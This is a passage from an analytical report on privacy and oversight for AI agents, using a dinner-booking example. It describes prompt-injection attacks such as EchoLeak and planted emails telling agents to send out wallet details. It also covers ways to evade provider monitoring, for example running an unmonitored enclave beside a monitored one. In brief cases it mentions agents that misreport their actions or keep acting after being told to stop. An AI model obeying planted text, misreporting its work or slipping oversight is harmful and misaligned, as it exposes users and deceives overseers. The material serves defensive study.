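The larger reservation is that Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype without the hardware privilege levels or the trusted start-up process. They estimate from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the total time. That estimate is plausible, but they measured speed and blocked attacks on a system without the barrier that is supposed to protect its supervisor.

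Omega also does not defend against physical attacks or side channels, and its security depends on AMD's hardware working correctly. The Fabricked and Mior attacks of 2026 showed that the hardware does not always do so. On a vulnerable machine, one such attack could expose all the agents inside, along with their policies and logs.

### When one agent asks another for help

Suppose the dinner agent, A, runs in an enclave. It asks a booking company's agent, B, which runs in another enclave, for a table for six at a restaurant that can cook without Szechuan peppercorn. B passes the request to the restaurant's own agent, C, which runs on an ordinary server without an enclave. The user's laptop has checked A, and A has checked B, but the company that hosts C can still read the request, including Mike's name if B copied the whole message.

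Even if C ran in an enclave, these separate checks would not add up to a proof for the user:

$$\text{Verified}(U,A) \land \text{Verified}(A,B) \land \text{Verified}(B,C) \not\Rightarrow \text{Verified}(U,C).$$

A's report describes A's software, so it can show the user that A checks other agents before sharing data, but B may apply a different standard. For example, the booking company might accept software that the user would have rejected because it stores every request for marketing. Forough and colleagues argue that whether the user can rely on C depends on the claims in each report, how the agents delegate work, and whether A and B have the authority to vouch for others. No current enclave hardware combines the reports by itself.

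They say that a complete method would have to cover the software at each step, the origin of each message, freshness, revocation and the limits of the delegated task, and that users would have to be able to check it efficiently. One way to write such a proof is to have each agent $i$ sign a record

$$L_i = \text{Sign}_i\big(m_i,\ H(x_i),\ H(x_{i+1}),\ H(y_i),\ s_i,\ n\big).$$

Here $m_i$ is the measurement of its software, $x_i$ the request it received, $x_{i+1}$ the request it passed on and $y_i$ its result. The permission $s_i$ sets out what it may do, and $n$ is the user's nonce. The laptop would then check that:

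- genuine hardware backs each signature, and nobody has revoked the software;
- the request that one agent sent is the request that the next received;
- every record contains the user's nonce;
- no agent gave the next one more permission than it had itself, so $s_{i+1} \subseteq s_i$.

In the dinner example, the permission might allow booking one table for six on Thursday and paying a small deposit, but not sharing guests' names. C could not produce a valid record from an ordinary server, so the laptop would detect that the record was missing, but by then C would already have the request. To protect Mike, B would have to check C before sending anything, and A would have to confirm in advance that B's software enforces this check.

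As of May 2026, Forough and colleagues knew of only partial methods for such chains. AttestMCP adds authenticated messages and proof of a server's capabilities to the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Without this, a tool server can claim any permission. BlockA2A records agents' actions on a blockchain so separate organisations can audit them. Omega measures the agents, models and tools it uses, but the survey concludes that it does not fully ensure freshness or trace the origin of results across long chains.

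Even if every message stays encrypted, the operator of the servers may see which agents communicated, when, and how many rounds of messages they exchanged. For example, a burst of traffic to a booking company followed by messages to five people would suggest a dinner, though details such as the guests' allergies would stay hidden.

A chain of valid records also cannot show that the user's instructions kept their meaning. Each agent receives them in ordinary language and can misread or rewrite them before passing them on. B might shorten "one guest has a severe allergy to Szechuan peppercorn" to "prefers mild food". Every signature and permission would still be valid, but the restaurant would not know about Mike's allergy.

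## What the agent sends out and what instructions it takes in

Suppose the dinner agent's model runs in a flawless enclave, the user's phone has checked the attestation report, and nobody can read or alter the agent's memory. The agent still has to ask someone which restaurants have a table for six and read emails from people the user has never met. Any search query, message or tool call that leaves the protected environment is an outgoing request, and whoever receives it can read it.

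### Green's argument

Matthew Green devised the dinner example to make this point, the day after Apple announced its new Siri in June 2026. Green accepts that private inference, which runs a model without letting its operator read the data, probably does what it promises. The argument continues in five steps:

1. An agent is useful because it already has the user's messages, contacts and notes.
2. Private inference keeps that data from the company running the model.
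3. A model that does nothing else is like an assistant locked in a room with no phone or internet. It can summarise messages but can't arrange a dinner.
4. To find a table and invite the guests, the agent has to send requests to outsiders, and each request reveals something.
5. The model decides what to write in those requests, so the user's privacy now depends on its judgement.

A carelessly designed agent might collect thirty facts about the guests and send them all to an ordinary chatbot, asking it to find a restaurant. Green considers this a natural design because the outside model would probably be more capable than the private one. The thirty facts could include Mike's affair, although only his allergy affects the choice of restaurant.

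One of the three adversaries Green worries about is the company that answers the agent's searches. Advertisers would value people's private conversations, which most companies cannot read, but an agent turns those conversations into search queries. The temptation to collect this data is greatest for a company that both runs the search engine and designs the agent, because it decides how much detail the queries contain. Green is arguing from incentives and gives no evidence that any company has built an agent to collect data this way.

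The second adversary is any stranger who can plant instructions in what the agent reads, and the third is the user's government. An agent with access to everything could look for signs of crime and report them. Green points to British rules for encrypted messengers and similar proposals in the European Union. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits government searches, but a private company could configure its agent to report crimes to the company, which could then pass the serious ones on to the government. Green thinks this would mainly take a different prompt and perhaps some extra training.

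Transparency logs would make such a change harder to hide. For example, a new instruction to report crimes would leave an entry in Meta's log, though outsiders could not read the instruction.

Green concludes that no cryptographic method can stop an agent from uploading facts that its designer told it to upload. Protection has to come from law, politics and commercial incentives. For some searches, though, cryptography can hide the query itself. In private information retrieval, a device fetches a record from a server without revealing which record it wants. In one common form, the device wants record $i$ from a database $D_1,\dots,D_N$. It sends an encrypted list $s$ with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and the server computes

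$$E(D_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}E(s_j)\,D_j$$

without decrypting anything. The server processes every record, so it cannot tell which one the device wanted. Apple uses private information retrieval to fetch ready-made emoji that match what a user types. It works well for a fixed database, but searching the live web this way would be far harder, and nothing can hide a booking from the restaurant.

### Whether Siri can reach the open internet

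A reader commented on Green's post that Siri's agents have no access to the public internet. According to the reader, the phone coordinates each task, general knowledge comes from an index that Apple builds by scraping the web in advance, and bookings might go through apps on the phone. The reader had not kept the sources for these claims.

Apple's statements support part of the reply. Apple (2026) says that Siri's index of personal data and its tools for acting inside apps work entirely on the device. Macworld's *How much Gemini is really inside Siri AI?* (2026) quotes the company's software chief, Craig Federighi, as saying that Google Search is not the foundation of the system. Neither statement shows that the agents are cut off from the web, and Apple also says that Siri gets up-to-date information from it.

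Apple appears to answer Siri's web searches. Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, says that when Siri needs information from the web, Apple may receive and store all or part of the request. Search data can also include the user's location, topics of interest and the context of a query. Apple labels this data with a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not tied to the user's account. Apple uses queries to fine-tune its search models, but users can turn off the settings that let it store searches to improve its services.

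On the day of the announcement, Federighi told reporters that users' requests are "never stored", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). This is consistent with the search policy if he meant only requests to Private Cloud Compute. Apple's requirements for that service govern how its servers handle data, but they do not limit what an agent looks up elsewhere. Apple may therefore be unable to read the guests' messages inside the enclave but still receive a query based on them.

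Users can turn on a report of what their device sends. Apple says the report covers requests to Private Cloud Compute and to optional extensions, but does not list web searches among the report's contents.

Booking through an app reveals information to the app's developer. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, which predates the new Siri, says that when Siri acts through an app, that app's terms and privacy policy apply.

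Keeping an agent off the open internet would still help against strangers, because the agent could not read a malicious web page or send data to an arbitrary site. But it would still receive emails and texts and send invitations.

### Meta's limits on web search

According to Meta, when a WhatsApp user asks about something the model doesn't know, such as today's news, the model writes a search query inside the enclave based on the user's prompt and the relevant conversation. The enclave sends the query in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to an outside search company. The results go back into the enclave, where the model uses them to answer. Users can turn web search off, and Meta applies several safeguards when it is on.

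| Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A query can have at most 100 characters | A short query can still contain a secret |
| The model can send at most five queries per prompt | The total grows with every prompt |
| Meta does not link queries to the user's identity | The text of a query may name someone |
| The user can see the exact query with the response | By then the query has already gone out |
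| The model has instructions to include only what the search needs | The model may misjudge what that is |

These limits put a ceiling on how much text can leave through searches. After $n$ prompts, it is

$$C(n)=5\times100\times n=500n\ \text{characters}.$$

The rules allow up to 500 characters in one prompt, so twenty prompts can hold up to 10,000, or roughly 1,700 English words. These figures are limits, not measurements of what leaks. Most queries are probably far shorter and contain nothing private.

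Meta applies its limit to each user prompt, which suits a chat. An agent arranging a dinner might work for days on a single prompt, and five searches would hardly be enough to compare restaurants. If its developer applied the same limit to each step instead, a twenty-step task would have the 10,000-character ceiling.

The length limit does more to stop bulk copying than to protect a particular fact, because sensitive facts can be short. "Mike Szechuan peppercorn allergy affair" is 39 characters long, a payment card number usually has 16 digits, and a 256-bit encryption key fits into 64 characters.

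Meta states in its threat model that prompt injection exposes nothing to outside parties because features built on the system share no data with anyone. That is reasonable for message summaries, which go only to the user, but not when web search is on, because a planted instruction could influence the query. Meta gives prompt injection as one reason for the five-query limit. The query goes to Meta and a search company, and the stranger who planted the instruction would not normally see it, so the design protects users more from strangers than from the companies that handle their searches.

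### How planted text leads to a leak

For a stranger to steal data through prompt injection, the agent needs three things, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta":

$$
\text{Theft possible} \Rightarrow \text{Private data} \land \text{Untrusted text} \land \text{Way out}.
$$

Planted text can make an agent hand private data to a stranger only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send information out. An ordinary errand can involve all three. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes an Apple demonstration in which Siri planned a party for a football match. Siri took the schedule from the internet, searched the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies, and prepared an invitation for a group chat.

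Forough and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability through which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data. The recipient did not have to click on anything, and the attacker needed no access to Microsoft's servers or the victim's computer.

*LivePI* (May 2026) tested agents by planting instructions in emails, local documents, group chats and other places. In one scenario, the instructions were to search the agent's workspace for cryptocurrency wallet details and email them to an outside address. Across the benchmark's scenarios, instructions planted in emails succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Those in local documents never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 but succeeded half the time against GLM-5, an open-weight model. These were controlled tests, so they don't measure how often such attacks happen in practice.

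Arranging a dinner for six could easily involve a group chat, and group-chat instructions succeeded against every model in the test. *LivePI* attributes this at least partly to how the agent handles chat messages. If that is right, replacing the model would not be enough to fix the problem.

The same malicious email could reach the dinner agent wherever it runs:

| Placement | How the data gets out | Protection that still works as designed |
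|---|---|---|
| User's laptop | The local model requests a message to the attacker, and the harness sends it | Signatures on the model and harness match |
| Ordinary cloud | The hosted model makes the same request | Encryption protects the traffic to and from the provider |
| Enclave | The model makes the request inside protected memory, and the harness sends it | Every attestation check passes |

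The attestation report stays valid after the theft, and so would any new one the phone requests, because the email arrives as data and doesn't change the software.

### Whether small models are easier to fool

OpenClaw's developers warn that small models are more vulnerable to prompt injection, which would be a disadvantage of running the agent on a laptop. The evidence from three studies is more mixed. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested open-weight models, most of them small enough for a personal computer. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested small and large models on the same tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results of a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to mislead agents.

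| Test | Models | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, November | 15, of which 13 had 1.7 to 12 billion parameters | 16.7% on average |
| Small and large models, October | 19, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5.4 | 3.2% to 41.9%, depending on the model |
| Public competition, March | 13 | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

The rates in different rows are not comparable, because the tasks, attacks and definitions of success differed. The October test is the most useful for comparing local with hosted models. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of $-0.28$ between a model's rate of successful attacks and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Squaring it gives 0.08, so the score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in that rate between models. The 3.2% figure is misleading because it reflects a spending cap on the test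 runs, not resistance to attack.

Xu and colleagues found that larger models in the open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families followed planted instructions more often than smaller ones. One likely reason is that small models are less able to carry out tasks of any kind, including the attacker's. A small model may fail to forward the user's mailbox for the same reason that it fails to book a restaurant. With one defence, four models resisted every attack but completed fewer than 10% of the user's tasks while under attack.

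In the competition, a model's family and training affected its resistance to attack more than its general capability did. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models succeeded against other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on less resistant models rarely worked on more resistant ones. A user who moves from a well-defended hosted model to a local one may therefore lose protection, and choosing a larger local model won't necessarily restore it. None of these tests compares small local models with the strongest hosted models of late 2026 on the same attacks.

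Even a low success rate may be dangerous because a stranger can send many emails at almost no cost. If attempts were independent, twenty emails would give a stranger a 10% chance of at least one success at the lowest rate in the competition and an 83% chance at the highest. Real attempts are not independent, though, and the competitors could see the whole conversation, which a stranger usually can't.

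### How quickly a fix arrives

Where the model runs has a clearer effect on how quickly users get new defences. On ordinary servers, the provider can retrain the model or add a filter, and everyone can have the change by their next request. An enclave provider has to log the new version first, but it can also revoke old versions, as Meta does.

With a local model, the developer has to publish an improved version and each user has to download it, often several gigabytes. Some users never will. The advantage is that nobody can change the model, for better or worse, without the user's consent.

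Some fixes do not require a new model. In a set of cases chosen because attacks often worked, Nguyen and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding defensive instructions to the prompt, though the instructions made some models less useful. Separate classifiers meant to catch harmful text left the rate at about 44%. A harness developer could send out better instructions the same day for both local and hosted models.

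### Limits that work in any placement

Theft requires private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, so a developer can prevent it by removing any one of them. The dinner agent needs the user's messages and has to read what guests write, so sending data out is usually the easiest to restrict.

ChatGPT has an optional setting called Lockdown Mode that limits web browsing to saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. With the setting on, ChatGPT could still suggest restaurants from saved pages, but it could not check whether a table was free tonight or book one. OpenAI announced the setting for organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

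OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says that, even with the setting on, planted text can still appear in a saved page or an uploaded file and lead to a wrong answer. In workspaces managed by an organisation, connected apps may remain available, and administrators have to decide which to allow. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything that an attacker might be able to see. The setting does not affect Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting will stop every leak.

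Lockdown Mode and an enclave protect against different people. Lockdown Mode makes it harder for a stranger to extract the conversation but leaves it readable on OpenAI's servers. An enclave hides the conversation from whoever runs the server, but a stranger can extract it as easily as before.

A less drastic method is to let the agent contact only approved destinations. OpenAI lets Codex users list the web domains the agent may reach and choose which kinds of request it may make. As with Omega's rule for booking sites, code that the model cannot change has to enforce the list, but this method works wherever the model runs.

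Xu and colleagues designed CapLite to set limits like these for each task. The model first sees only the user's request and lists the actions it will take, before it reads any emails or web pages. For a request $q$, let $W(q)$ be that list, $G(q)$ the names, amounts and addresses that the user stated, and $V$ any values the user confirms later. CapLite allows an action $w$ with critical details $a_1,\dots,a_k$, such as its recipient or amount, only if

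$$
w\in W(q)\ \land\ \forall i:\ a_i\in G(q)\cup V.
$$

If a planted email told the dinner agent to forward the user's mailbox, the code would block it because forwarding is not on the list of allowed actions. The email also could not add a stranger to the guest list. If the agent found a suitable restaurant that the user had not named, it would have to ask before booking.

Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with four earlier defences, which rely on the agent's own model to write the rules, plan or program that the code enforces. The table shows averages across the same 15 models.

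| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.1% |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against CapLite in 13,935 attempts, but CapLite halved the number of tasks the agents completed when they were not under attack. In 43% of the failures without an attack, the model's initial list of actions left out one that the task needed. The tests counted a task as failed whenever CapLite asked the user a question, so a person willing to answer would get somewhat better results. A stronger model might plan better, but the tests did not include frontier models.

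CapLite checks where a message goes but not what its text contains. An invitation sent to the right people would pass even if it mentioned someone's affair. Planted text can still affect the agent's final answer to the user.

User approval can catch some of what these rules miss. The agent could show each query, booking and invitation before sending it, whereas Meta's display shows searches afterwards. Green mentions carefully reading every outgoing invitation as one possible defence. But a twenty-step task could produce many requests, and people who have approved nineteen harmless ones may not read the twentieth. It makes sense for code to block unknown destinations automatically, so that the user only has to review messages that contain private facts. Even then, the user has to read the whole invitation, because a prompt that shows only the six recipients would look normal.

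## What the provider can still see and stop

The defences described so far protect an honest user from other people. But suppose the user tells the dinner agent to ask each of the five guests for a $200 deposit that no restaurant requested. The agent has read years of messages and can write to each guest as the user would, so the requests would be convincing. An attestation report would not help the guests. Unless they become suspicious, they depend on the model's provider to notice the fraud and stop it.

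That company's oversight consists of five powers:

1. It can see use, through staff or through software that reads the requests and replies.
2. It can block a request, for example by refusing to write the messages.
3. It can link requests to an account, and so recognise a plan spread over several conversations.
4. It can cut off access by suspending the account.
5. It can correct the model or withdraw it.

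| Power | Ordinary cloud | Provider's enclave with anonymous access | Open-weight model on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| See use | Yes, within its retention terms | Only what the enclave's software releases | No |
| Block a request | Yes | Yes, if a safety check runs inside | No, apart from refusals trained into the model |
| Link requests to an account | Yes | Not by design | No |
| Cut off access | Yes, for one account | For everyone at once, but hardly for one person | No |
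| Correct or withdraw the model | Yes, by the next request | Yes, after logging a new version | Only for users who choose to update |

These powers depend much more on where the model runs than on where the harness runs. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) describes someone who moves an OpenClaw agent into an enclave at Amazon but connects it to Claude. Amazon cannot read the agent's memory, but every prompt still goes to Anthropic, which keeps all five powers.

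### Oversight of a hosted model

Providers use these powers on ordinary servers. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell whether that number is high. Reports are due to begin in early 2027. OpenAI can also end chats that fixate on violence, and ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even if they show no violent intent.

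Providers also act against organised groups. The legal commentary *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) cites OpenAI's disruption of an Iranian government disinformation operation in 2024. Providers can respond to misuse with measures ranging from a warning to a ban.

The power to link requests matters most for careful misusers, who avoid asking for anything alarming in one go. A product policy head at OpenAI, Aleah Houze, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. If $R$ is a classifier's estimate of danger and $\tau$ the level that triggers an alert, the provider may find that

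$$
R(x_i)<\tau\ \text{for every request } i,\quad\text{but}\quad R(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ge\tau .
$$

A filter that checks each request separately would never raise an alert. OpenAI also wants to catch people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate several accounts or disguise an attack as routine research.

This monitoring sometimes protects the account holder. Anthropic says it has seen attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, and that some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company found these cases difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. The thief's requests arrive under a legitimate customer's name, so an identity check would not stop them.

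A pattern of misuse that the provider misses can do more harm when the model is stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, places the Astra model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Providers therefore also control who gets access. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to business customers generally but restricts Mythos 5.1 to organisations it has vetted, because of that model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

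A person can get around a ban by going to another company or by dividing the work among several from the start. De Mello Barreto suggests a central reporting system so that developers can warn one another. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it.

Oversight also covers agents that misbehave without a malicious user. OpenAI wants to detect an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. OpenAI also has always-on agents called "dots", each with its own computer, and runs a separate check before they act, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

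A provider can have access to every word and still not understand what its model is doing. A log contains what the model wrote and which tools it called, but not necessarily why it called them. If the dinner agent got a table by cancelling a stranger's reservation, it might summarise the task as "found a table for six", and a monitor that relied on the summary would miss the problem. The provider also can't work out how much it missed by counting what it caught. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes one way to get better evidence. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside a secure environment on its premises.

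### Keeping the alert without the conversation

Under zero data retention, a provider loses most of its ability to link requests because it deletes each one before the next arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic have both developed systems to restore that ability for business customers without storing readable conversations.

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across them. If it finds one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff still don't see the conversation. A customer who appeals can choose to share it.

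The August announcement doesn't mention enclaves or attestation. Based on that description, customers would have to trust OpenAI's account of what the software sends back, or rely on their own network controls.

Anthropic had argued that it needed to hold the data itself. In a risk report that month, it predicted that its 30-day retention rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called the rule essential. The rule did prove unpopular. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Many of the more than 100 business customers Anthropic consulted, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention.

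Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September and released it in public beta in November. Customers hold the monitoring data, decide who reviews flagged activity and can use their own encryption keys. Kovacs (2026) says in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system helps zero-retention customers spot misuse spread across many requests. Pogorelec (2026) also reports the launch in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

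The history still exists under both systems. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia's view that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Gogia considers OpenAI's approach feasible but hard to verify, and thinks it shifts investigation to the customer.

That works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose credentials have been stolen has every reason to open its records to find the thief. But if the customer is running the fraud, it also holds the evidence. OpenAI could suspend the account based on the alert, but it could not check whether the alert was right unless the customer cooperated. A guilty customer would refuse to share the conversations, and so might an innocent law firm with a duty of confidentiality.

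This matters because alerts about rare behaviour are often wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one account in 10,000 is misusing a model, and that the software catches 90% of those accounts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. The share of alerts that are correct is then

$$
\frac{0.9\times0.0001}{0.9\times0.0001+0.001\times0.9999}\approx8\%.
$$

About eleven alerts in twelve would concern an innocent customer. A reviewer who could read the conversations would clear many of these alerts quickly. A provider that has only a category and a severity score must ask each customer for help, tolerate more wrongful suspensions, or wait for stronger signals and miss more real misuse.

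OpenAI designed its system for eligible business and API customers. People with ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions stay under the consumer rules.

### When the model is on the user's machine

If the user runs an open-weight model on a laptop, the model's developer can't reliably use any of the five powers. The developer doesn't see the request for false deposits and has no account to suspend.

Nobody can recall published weights, because each download is a complete copy that works without the developer. The developer can remove the file from its site, but people who already have it can keep running it and pass it on. Anyone with the weights can also change them, for example to remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. If the developer later publishes a safer version, honest users may install it while someone committing fraud keeps the old one.

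The developer therefore has the most control before release, when it can test the model and decide whether to publish it. That decision has to cover every later use, including uses the developer did not anticipate when testing.

A model can run locally without being open-weight. Apple can replace its on-device models through software updates, though it doesn't see what people ask them. A supplier using the renewable keys that Microsoft's security staff recommend could withdraw a model by refusing to renew access, unless someone has already extracted the weights.

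Public evidence about misuse of local models is thin, and a count of known cases would say little about how common it is. If $M$ cases occur and a fraction $d$ come to light, the number of known cases is

$$
O=dM .
$$

For a hosted model, $d$ depends on the provider's monitoring and on how much it chooses to publish. For a local model, no company has a record, so a case comes to light only through something like a police search of the laptop or a confession. The victims usually can't help, because a fraudulent message rarely shows which model wrote it. To use invented figures, 50 known hosted cases at a detection rate of 50% would imply 100 in total, whereas five known local cases at a rate of 1% would imply 500. A shorter list of known local cases would therefore be weak evidence that local misuse is rarer.

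Serious misusers may also often prefer hosted models, because the most capable models can't be downloaded and running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware. The exposed servers that SentinelLABS and Censys counted mostly ran fairly small models. These servers also make investigation harder, because a misuser could run a model on a stranger's machine without owning the hardware. But a scan can only count the available servers and can't show what people do with them.

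De Mello Barreto expects that some AI companies might move towards local models, or towards computing on encrypted data, in ways that make monitoring difficult. Investigators would then need the user's device to find out what happened. Other companies could still stop some of the harm, since an email provider can block fraudulent messages and a bank can freeze a payment. But each would see only the step that reached it, and usually later than a model provider would have.

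### What may leave the enclave

An enclave lets a provider block requests it can't read. A safety classifier, a model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds, runs inside the protected memory and checks each request before the main model answers. The measurement can cover the classifier too, so an outside inspector could confirm that the approved program sends every request through the classifier, and the user could confirm that the program doesn't pass the text to the provider.

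The designer then has to decide what the classifier may report to the outside.

| What leaves | What the provider learns | What the provider still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing about the requests | Notice a new kind of misuse or a faulty classifier |
| A count | That the enclaves refused, say, 40 fraud requests today | Find out who made them |
| A verdict linked to an account | That a certain customer triggered the fraud check | Confirm that the verdict was right |

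Meta's design comes close to the first option because it hides the results of the classification models inside its enclaves even from Meta's own staff. The protection works the same way whether the models check for misuse or sort requests for some other reason.

Counts could leave Meta's system more easily. Meta already lets its enclaves export numerical counters unfiltered because it says they contain no user data, though staff first review which counters an application may export. It also releases a few figures on processor and memory use, at intervals it considers safe. A count of refused requests could be exported as another counter, and would show whether an attack was under way or a new classifier was refusing far too many requests.

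Even a count can identify someone. If the dinner agent's user is the only person connected at three in the morning, a rise from zero refusals to one reveals that user's verdict. Two larger counts can do the same. If $C(S)$ is the number of flagged people in a group $S$, then

$$
C(S\cup\{\text{Mike}\})-C(S)
$$

is 1 if the classifier flagged Mike and 0 if it didn't. A minimum group size prevents the simplest version of this leak but not the subtraction, so the enclave also has to control which groups it counts.

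A verdict can be as short as one bit, a yes or no. If the enclave releases one bit per check, then $n$ checks release at most $n$ bits, whatever the model inside does. This strictly limits how much text anyone can copy out. But one bit can still reveal something private, such as whether someone is having an affair, so the enclave has to restrict the questions as well as the length of the answers.

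Anonymous access makes it hard to ban one person. In Meta's system, someone whose request the classifier refused could try different wording with a new anonymous credential, and the enclave would have no record of the first attempt. To ban that person, Meta would need the enclave to release a verdict linked to an identity, which the anonymous credential is meant to prevent.

Meta can still act on all users at once. It can revoke a version of the software, including a model that turns out to be harmful. It says it would consider disabling Private Processing altogether if a vulnerability weakened its guarantees and no fix was close.

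A user could also rent a confidential virtual machine and load an open-weight model into it. The cloud company could close the account or switch off the machine if a victim complained, but it couldn't see the requests. The model's developer would have no more control over the model than if it ran on the user's laptop.

### Monitoring within limits that others can check

Some researchers want to use enclaves to give providers more oversight than Meta's design allows, but only of an agreed kind. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that safety does not require broad access to user data, and that enclaves, encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine access by staff.

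The talk also lists trust boundaries, operational trade-offs, appeals, incidents and software updates as difficulties. When a new kind of fraud appears, for example, a provider wants to update its classifier within hours. But outsiders would need time to check that the new classifier looks only for fraud before it runs on people's messages.

Gloria Z's proposal addresses part of this. The essay came from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of very advanced AI, but does not necessarily represent the institute's position. Under the proposal, every request would pass through safety classifiers inside an enclave. Flagged requests would go to a second private system, which would decide how to handle them under its own privacy rules. An auditor would request the same kind of attestation report that a user's phone requests, and could confirm that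 the checks were in place without reading anyone's messages. The same method could show that a government was not using the system for surveillance.

The provider could prove that the rules were enforced, but it would give up most human review of individual cases. Users would depend on the judgement of two automated systems, and everyone would depend on the chip makers. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem, and the attacks on AMD and Intel processors show that the risk is real.

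Even with perfect hardware, a data-centre operator can also run a second confidential virtual machine, without safety checks, beside the monitored one. Neither machine can observe the other, and the monitored one continues to produce valid reports because attestation shows only what is running inside one enclave, not whether anything else is running elsewhere.

Gloria Z calculates what this could mean for an international agreement to limit the training of AI models. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, and hides 1% of its capacity. It would reach $10^{24}$ operations, a strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI, in

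$$
\frac{10^{24}}{0.01\times10^{4}\times10^{15}}=10^{7}\ \text{seconds},
$$

or a little under four months. Auditors might detect the hidden work from power use, network traffic and surprise tests, but nobody has a settled method. For consumers the danger is more ordinary. A provider could show auditors a monitored service and quietly run an unmonitored one for a favoured customer.

A different design limits what the monitor may look for. A language model that searches conversations for plans to make a biological weapon can search them for political opinions just as easily, because only its instructions have to change. Under ordinary monitoring, customers cannot see those instructions. In an "auditor in a box", the customer and provider would settle them in advance:

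1. They sign a plan that lists what the monitor may look for and what it may report.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The provider encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores it, but cannot read it afterwards.
3. The provider submits a question. The enclave compares it with the plan and rejects it if it falls outside.
4. The enclave decrypts the conversations, answers the question and releases only the agreed output, such as one yes or no.

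For the dinner agent, the plan might permit the question "does this account show a pattern of payment fraud?" but no questions about the guests' private lives. The provider would again be able to link requests and, if the plan allowed it, suspend the account.

In return, the customer gives up zero retention. Encrypted conversations would be kept for as long as the plan required, and an attacker who broke the enclave could read them all. The provider could not look for anything new without another negotiation. A bank with lawyers may find this acceptable. An ordinary user would probably have to accept whatever plan the provider offered, but could at least see it.

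The monitor can also make mistakes or be misled by planted text. Its model would be open-weight because both sides need to inspect it, but someone planning misuse could then practise evading an identical copy. Choosing at random among several models would make this harder. A wrongly flagged customer could submit missing context inside the enclave, and a public record of appeals would expose anyone who kept trying small changes until one passed. The scheme exists only as a demonstration so far, and there is little evidence of how well it would withstand a determined customer.

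| Approach | Who can examine a flagged conversation | What the provider gives up | What the user or customer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitoring | The provider's approved reviewers | Very little | Privacy from the provider |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's new business systems | The customer's chosen reviewers | Direct access to the evidence | Time and money spent investigating |
| Meta's design for WhatsApp | Nobody at Meta | Knowledge of who misuses the service | Comparatively little |
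| Gloria Z's proposal | A second private system | Most human review | A human hearing, unless the rules add one |
| Signed monitoring plan | Software inside the enclave | Freedom to search for new things | Zero retention |

### Unseen misuse and agents that report on their users

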